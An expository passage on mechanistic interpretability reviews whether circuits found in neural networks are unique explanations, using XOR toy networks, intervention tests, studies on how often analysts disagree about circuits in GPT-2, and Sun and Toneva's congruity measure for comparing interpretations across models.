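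Pretrained language models have too many circuits to list, but one can list all the subsets of a small group of neurons. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) did this for models from three families as they answered questions in ordinary language. Non-uniqueness occurred in these real models too. Alternative groups were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. Zero ablation and resampling gave completely different results for the same neurons.

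### Comparing circuits by their answers

A series of blog posts in 2026 looked for tests that could choose among the surviving circuits. The experimenters trained MLPs with two hidden layers of two to four neurons on XOR, AND, OR and implication. They described each circuit by the neurons it keeps and the connections it keeps between them. For an XOR network, several sets of neurons gave perfect circuits, and many of these sets were not subsets of one another. Each set also allowed several choices of connections. Several circuits tied for the fewest connections, so that criterion could not select just one. They therefore compared sets of neurons first, keeping as many connections as possible in each.

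They first compared only inputs and outputs. On the four exact inputs, the leading circuits all agreed with the full model. Adding random noise to the inputs made every circuit sometimes disagree with the full model, but did not clearly separate the two best circuits, numbered 34 and 44. Circuit 34 gave the same yes-or-no answer as the full model more often, but its logits seemed to follow the full model's less closely on the input (0, 0). They also tried extreme inputs such as (0, 10), which should get the same answer as (0, 1), but these did not separate the two circuits either.

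The results also depended on how much noise the full model saw in training. The network described so far had learned from noisy inputs, so training had shaped its behaviour around the four points as well as on them. The circuits of another network, trained with almost no noise, differed more, but their rankings were inconsistent. Circuit 44 handled noise better than circuit 47 but did worse on extreme inputs. Under noise, some circuits computed XOR more reliably than the full model, which is a reason to doubt that they explain it.

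Testing more inputs can rule out circuits that agree with the full model on only a few, but it can't distinguish the counting and comparing circuits on Boolean inputs, because they agree on all four. Their outputs differ for other numbers. At (3, 1), the counting circuit outputs 4 − 6 = −2, the comparing circuit outputs 2, and the full model outputs 0. If outputs up to 0.5 are treated as "false", only the counting circuit matches the full model there. But the network wasn't trained to produce any particular output at (3, 1), so this match is weak evidence about how it handles Boolean inputs.

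### Interventions inside and outside the circuit

The experimenters next changed the values of neurons directly. Changing a neuron shared by the circuit and the full model should affect both outputs in the same way if the circuit is good. With values from the neurons' normal range, circuit 34 followed the full model slightly better than circuit 44. With extreme values, most circuits passed, probably because the activation function, tanh, flattens out for large inputs and hides the differences between circuits.

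If a neuron outside the circuit is irrelevant, changing it should leave the behaviour intact. Both leading circuits passed this test with normal values, but every candidate failed with extreme values.

That last result is less serious than it seems. In the four-neuron example, setting r to 10 makes the output "true" on every input, whether or not r normally matters to the answer. Any neuron with a non-zero connection to the output can fix the output if its value is large enough. A test that allows such values rejects every circuit smaller than the network, so it can't help us choose among them. The failure does show that neurons outside a circuit can affect the output, so an explanation that ignores them holds only while their values stay within some range. Hadad and colleagues state that range explicitly when they certify patching robustness.

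Circuit 34 did best on average across the four kinds of intervention, but the experimenters did not consider the gap large enough to settle the question.

### Swapping the circuit and its surroundings

The clearest result came from treating the whole circuit as one component and the rest of the network as its surroundings. The experimenters ran the network on a normal input and an altered one, then copied the values of either the circuit or its surroundings from one run into the other.

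| Test | Run on | Values copied in | The circuit passes if | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | altered input | circuit's normal values | the normal answer returns | several perfect |
| Necessity | normal input | circuit's altered values | the normal answer disappears | several perfect |
| Completeness | altered input | surroundings' normal values | the normal answer does not return | circuit 34 highest |
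| Independence | normal input | surroundings' altered values | the normal answer remains | circuit 34 highest |

The sufficiency and independence tests both combine a normal circuit with altered surroundings, but they probably differ in what the network recomputes. The sufficiency test fixes the circuit's values, whereas in the independence test the altered surroundings can feed into the circuit and disrupt it.

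These tests identified a best set of neurons but not a best set of connections, since every choice of connections within circuit 34 got the same scores. This is expected if the tests only copy neuron values inside the full model, because the calculation then never uses the list of kept connections. To tell the choices apart, the experimenters would need to cut connections one at a time or examine the weights, which they planned to do next.

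The highest score also doesn't guarantee a good explanation. In the four-neuron network, neither small circuit passes the completeness test. Suppose the altered input is (0, 0) and the normal one is (0, 1). Copying the normal values of r and s into the altered run restores the output of 1 without the counting circuit, so the counting circuit fails. Copying p and q instead has the same effect, so the comparing circuit fails too. Only the full set of four neurons satisfactorily explains what produces XOR in this network.

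### Whether stricter tests can restore uniqueness

One reply to these results, which Méloux and colleagues suggest themselves, is that the usual tests are too weak. They propose using stronger criteria based on causal abstraction, or combining several criteria.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a small example. A network copies one input bit X into two internal nodes, A and B, and outputs A OR B. A alone and B alone both explain the network perfectly when judged by ordinary inputs and outputs. Requiring the smallest circuit doesn't decide between them, because they are the same size and interchangeable.

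In this network, changing one node at a time rules out the smaller circuits. If X is 1 and the experimenter sets A to 0, the full network still outputs 1, but the circuit containing only A predicts 0. If X is 0 and the experimenter sets A to 1, the network outputs 1, but the circuit containing only B predicts 0. Only the circuit with both nodes predicts every result, so it is the only explanation left.

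Interchange interventions have a similar effect on the XOR network. Matching "at least one input is 1" to p alone fails. If the base is (0, 1) and the source is (0, 0), swapping p should make the answer "false", but s keeps it "true". Matching that value to p, r and s together works, because their sum is 0 when both inputs are 0 and 2 in every other case. With q matched to "both inputs are 1", the output is

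2 × (a OR b) − 2 × (a AND b),

so every swap gives the predicted answer. No group of whole neurons can play the role of "only a is 1" in the same way. To turn the answer on (1, 0) to "false", a swap from (0, 0) has to remove the contributions of both p and r. But a group that contains p also carries a signal on (0, 1), where "only a is 1" is false, so copying it into (0, 0) wrongly produces "true". The intervention therefore rejects the comparing algorithm as an account of the whole network, although the comparing circuit is perfect when it runs by itself.

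This reply addresses the result directly, since it keeps the goal of a single explanation and rules out some of the competing ones. But it can't be a complete answer, because the 159 minimal mappings in the XOR network had already passed interchange interventions perfectly.

The result of any such test also depends on which translations between neurons and symbols it allows. Sutter and colleagues showed in 2025 that, under mild assumptions, unrestricted translations let any circuit count as an implementation of any algorithm, a result cited by Sun and Toneva (2026) in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. Researchers therefore have to limit the translations and justify the limit.

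### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Another reply is that it may not matter if many explanations pass. Méloux and colleagues note that an explanation may not need to be unique if its purpose is to predict or control a network, but that non-uniqueness is a problem if interpretability is supposed to provide understanding.

The reply is right about prediction on known inputs, where either explanation can be used to predict the XOR network's output. Control, however, involves changing the network, and both explanations are wrong about what some changes would do. The counting explanation implies that deleting p would destroy the behaviour, but the network still computes XOR without it. The comparing explanation implies that q can be deleted safely, but without q the network outputs "true" on (1, 1). Judging explanations by how well they support control therefore still requires interventions,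 and it rules out both of these explanations.

If explanations that pass every test also predict the effects of every intervention anyone intends to make, the remaining differences between them may not matter in practice. But this argument replaces the question of how the network performs the task with the question of which description is good enough for a given purpose, and a description that is good enough for one purpose can fail for another.

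Agreement between explanations also matters in itself for some purposes. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to file documents that describe the system's general logic. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) argues that circuits are useful evidence for this only if two competent analysts would file compatible accounts. Mahale tested this with GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, varying choices such as the search objective, ablation, scoring measure and size threshold, and using only settings from published work. An automatic procedure then turned each circuit into a short statement about whether it was mainly in early, middle or late layers, and whether it was small or spread out.

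Of 15,840 combinations of settings, 7,561 yielded a circuit that passed the chosen threshold. Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement (41%) was that the behaviour came from a widely distributed circuit in the early layers, and the next most common (28%) was that it came from a small circuit in the late layers. Fixing the scoring measure, the most influential choice, reduced disagreement only to 59%.

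Some of this disagreement comes from comparing circuits of very different sizes, which ranged from 10 edges to 10,000. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and considered only the layers, the statements still differed 27% of the time. Random circuits of equal size differed 38% of the time, so the searches found something real. But a regulator would be unlikely to accept a technical document if another analyst would have named a different part of the model about a quarter of the time.

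### Different circuits, one mechanism

The remaining reply is that different circuits may implement the same mechanism. Makou and colleagues tested a version of this with their 75 circuits for copying repeated text. The model reads five words followed by a target word, then ten unrelated words, then the first five again, and has to produce the target. The researchers drew the words from four bands based on their frequency in the training data, with a fifth, mixed condition as a control. They extracted three circuits per condition from each of five models. The same rule solves the task in every band, so only the familiarity of the words changes.

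Circuits from different bands differed considerably. In the largest model, their average overlap was 0.37, so two circuits of equal size would share about 54% of their edges. Alone, this evidence might suggest that the model copies rare and common words in different ways.

In the four larger models, circuits were right 88–96% of the time on their own band and 86–95% on the others, which suggests that they were not specialized to their own band. A core made up only of edges found in all five conditions lost accuracy in these models, but the edges found in at least three conditions recovered at least 99% of that loss. Circuits from the same band overlapped only slightly more than circuits from different bands, which means much of the variation came from rerunning the search. Makou and colleagues call the apparent difference between bands "phantom specialization".

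A negative result like this is convincing only if the same tests can detect a real difference, so the researchers built a case with two mechanisms. They trained ten small transformers on a task in which the opening token determines the rule, which is either to copy an answer from the prompt or to ignore the prompt and recall a memorized answer. Seven models learned both rules, and in six of those, ablation confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and recall on MLPs. In these six, the average overlap was 0.79 between circuits for the same rule and 0.21 between circuits for different rules. Adding the components specific to one rule to the core shared by both did not help on the other rule.

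The control makes the main finding much more credible, but the evidence has three weaknesses. In the largest model, circuits found with common words were right on only 72% of sequences of rarer words, while circuits found with rarer words were right on 92% of sequences of common ones. The circuits found with rarer words are larger, which may explain the gap, but the gap still means that the circuits are not fully interchangeable. Interchange interventions between word-frequency bands succeeded at least 94% of the time in the larger models, but they were made in late layers, at the position where the model gives its answer. The residual stream may already contain the answer there, so copying it would work however the model had computed the answer. The study also could not detect whether the model uses different token positions or features for different bands.

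The same pattern appeared in a second task, choosing a verb that agrees with its subject. Circuits differed between bands but transferred well from one to another, and only one of the five models showed a small, statistically reliable advantage for circuits on their own band.

These results partly address the non-uniqueness problem by showing that two circuits with little overlap don't necessarily implement different mechanisms. But Makou and colleagues chose a task that they believed the model solves in only one way, so we can't use the study to estimate how often circuits with equal scores represent different algorithms. The counting and comparing circuits would also transfer perfectly between any two sets of Boolean inputs, because both are always right, so success on new inputs can't establish whether two circuits share a mechanism.

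Mahale considered this reply and found evidence against it. The median pair of circuits in that study shared only 4% of their edges, and their answers agreed no more often than chance. Circuits that express one mechanism ought to agree far more often. However, some of those circuits may not have performed the task well enough to count as explanations. Just over half passed a threshold for how much performance falls when the circuit is removed. Only 13 of 3,960 candidates failed that threshold, whereas 63–78% failed each of the other three measures. As with an AND gate, removing a few edges can break a behaviour that those edges can't produce alone.

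Makou and colleagues kept the method fixed and changed the words, while Mahale changed the method, including what counts as success. Quite possibly, one method keeps finding versions of the same mechanism and different methods find different parts of the model.

### Comparing explanations through their implementations

Sun and Toneva argue that comparing individual circuits is ill-defined, because many circuits can fit one algorithm and many algorithms can fit one circuit. They propose instead that two interpretations are equivalent if the same networks implement both. They measure the distance between two interpretations by how far a network that implements one can be from the nearest network that implements the other.

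Nobody can list all these networks, so Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence from samples. They take two models and make variants of each by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave its interpretation unchanged. They then check whether a model's internal representations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other model, based on how well a linear map can turn one set into the other. If the two models share an interpretation, each should come out closer about half the time. The score, called congruity, is

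1 − |s/n − 1|,

where n is the number of rounds and s is how often a model was closer to its own variant. Each round makes two comparisons, one for each model. If every model is always closer to its own variant, s is 2n and the score is 0. If the comparisons split evenly, s equals n and the score is 1.

They first tested the method on models whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10, and they wrote six algorithms, four that sort the numbers and two that count them. For each algorithm, they produced 100 transformers with different weights and architectures. Pairs of models with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs of a sorting model and a counting model averaged 0.01. All the models were at least 96% accurate, so the method detected differences that accuracy alone would have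 missed.

Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 small and medium use one circuit for the indirect-object task and that the Pythia models, a family of open language models, use another. Congruity scores were largely consistent with this, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them, though two Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models. If such results hold up, researchers could study a small model and apply the explanation to a larger one that shares it.

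The theory also shows when representations are informative. Let κ be the largest distance between two implementations of the same interpretation. Sun and Toneva prove that

distance between interpretations ≤ κ₁ + κ₂ + distance between representations + approximation errors.

If an interpretation is so vague that very different networks implement it, κ is large and similar representations are weak evidence that two models share it. "The network computes XOR" is this vague because it covers the counting circuit, the comparing circuit and every other circuit that gives the right answers. A more specific interpretation has fewer implementations, so similar representations are stronger evidence.

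Congruity also changes the question, because it estimates whether two models share an interpretation without identifying it. It relies on knowing which components lie outside each model's circuit. In the XOR network, someone who accepted the counting circuit would treat r and s as irrelevant and alter them to make variants, while someone who accepted the comparing circuit would alter p and q. They would then sample from different sets of networks. For GPT-2 and Pythia, Sun and Toneva took the circuits from published studies, so their congruity scores partly depend on those circuits being right.
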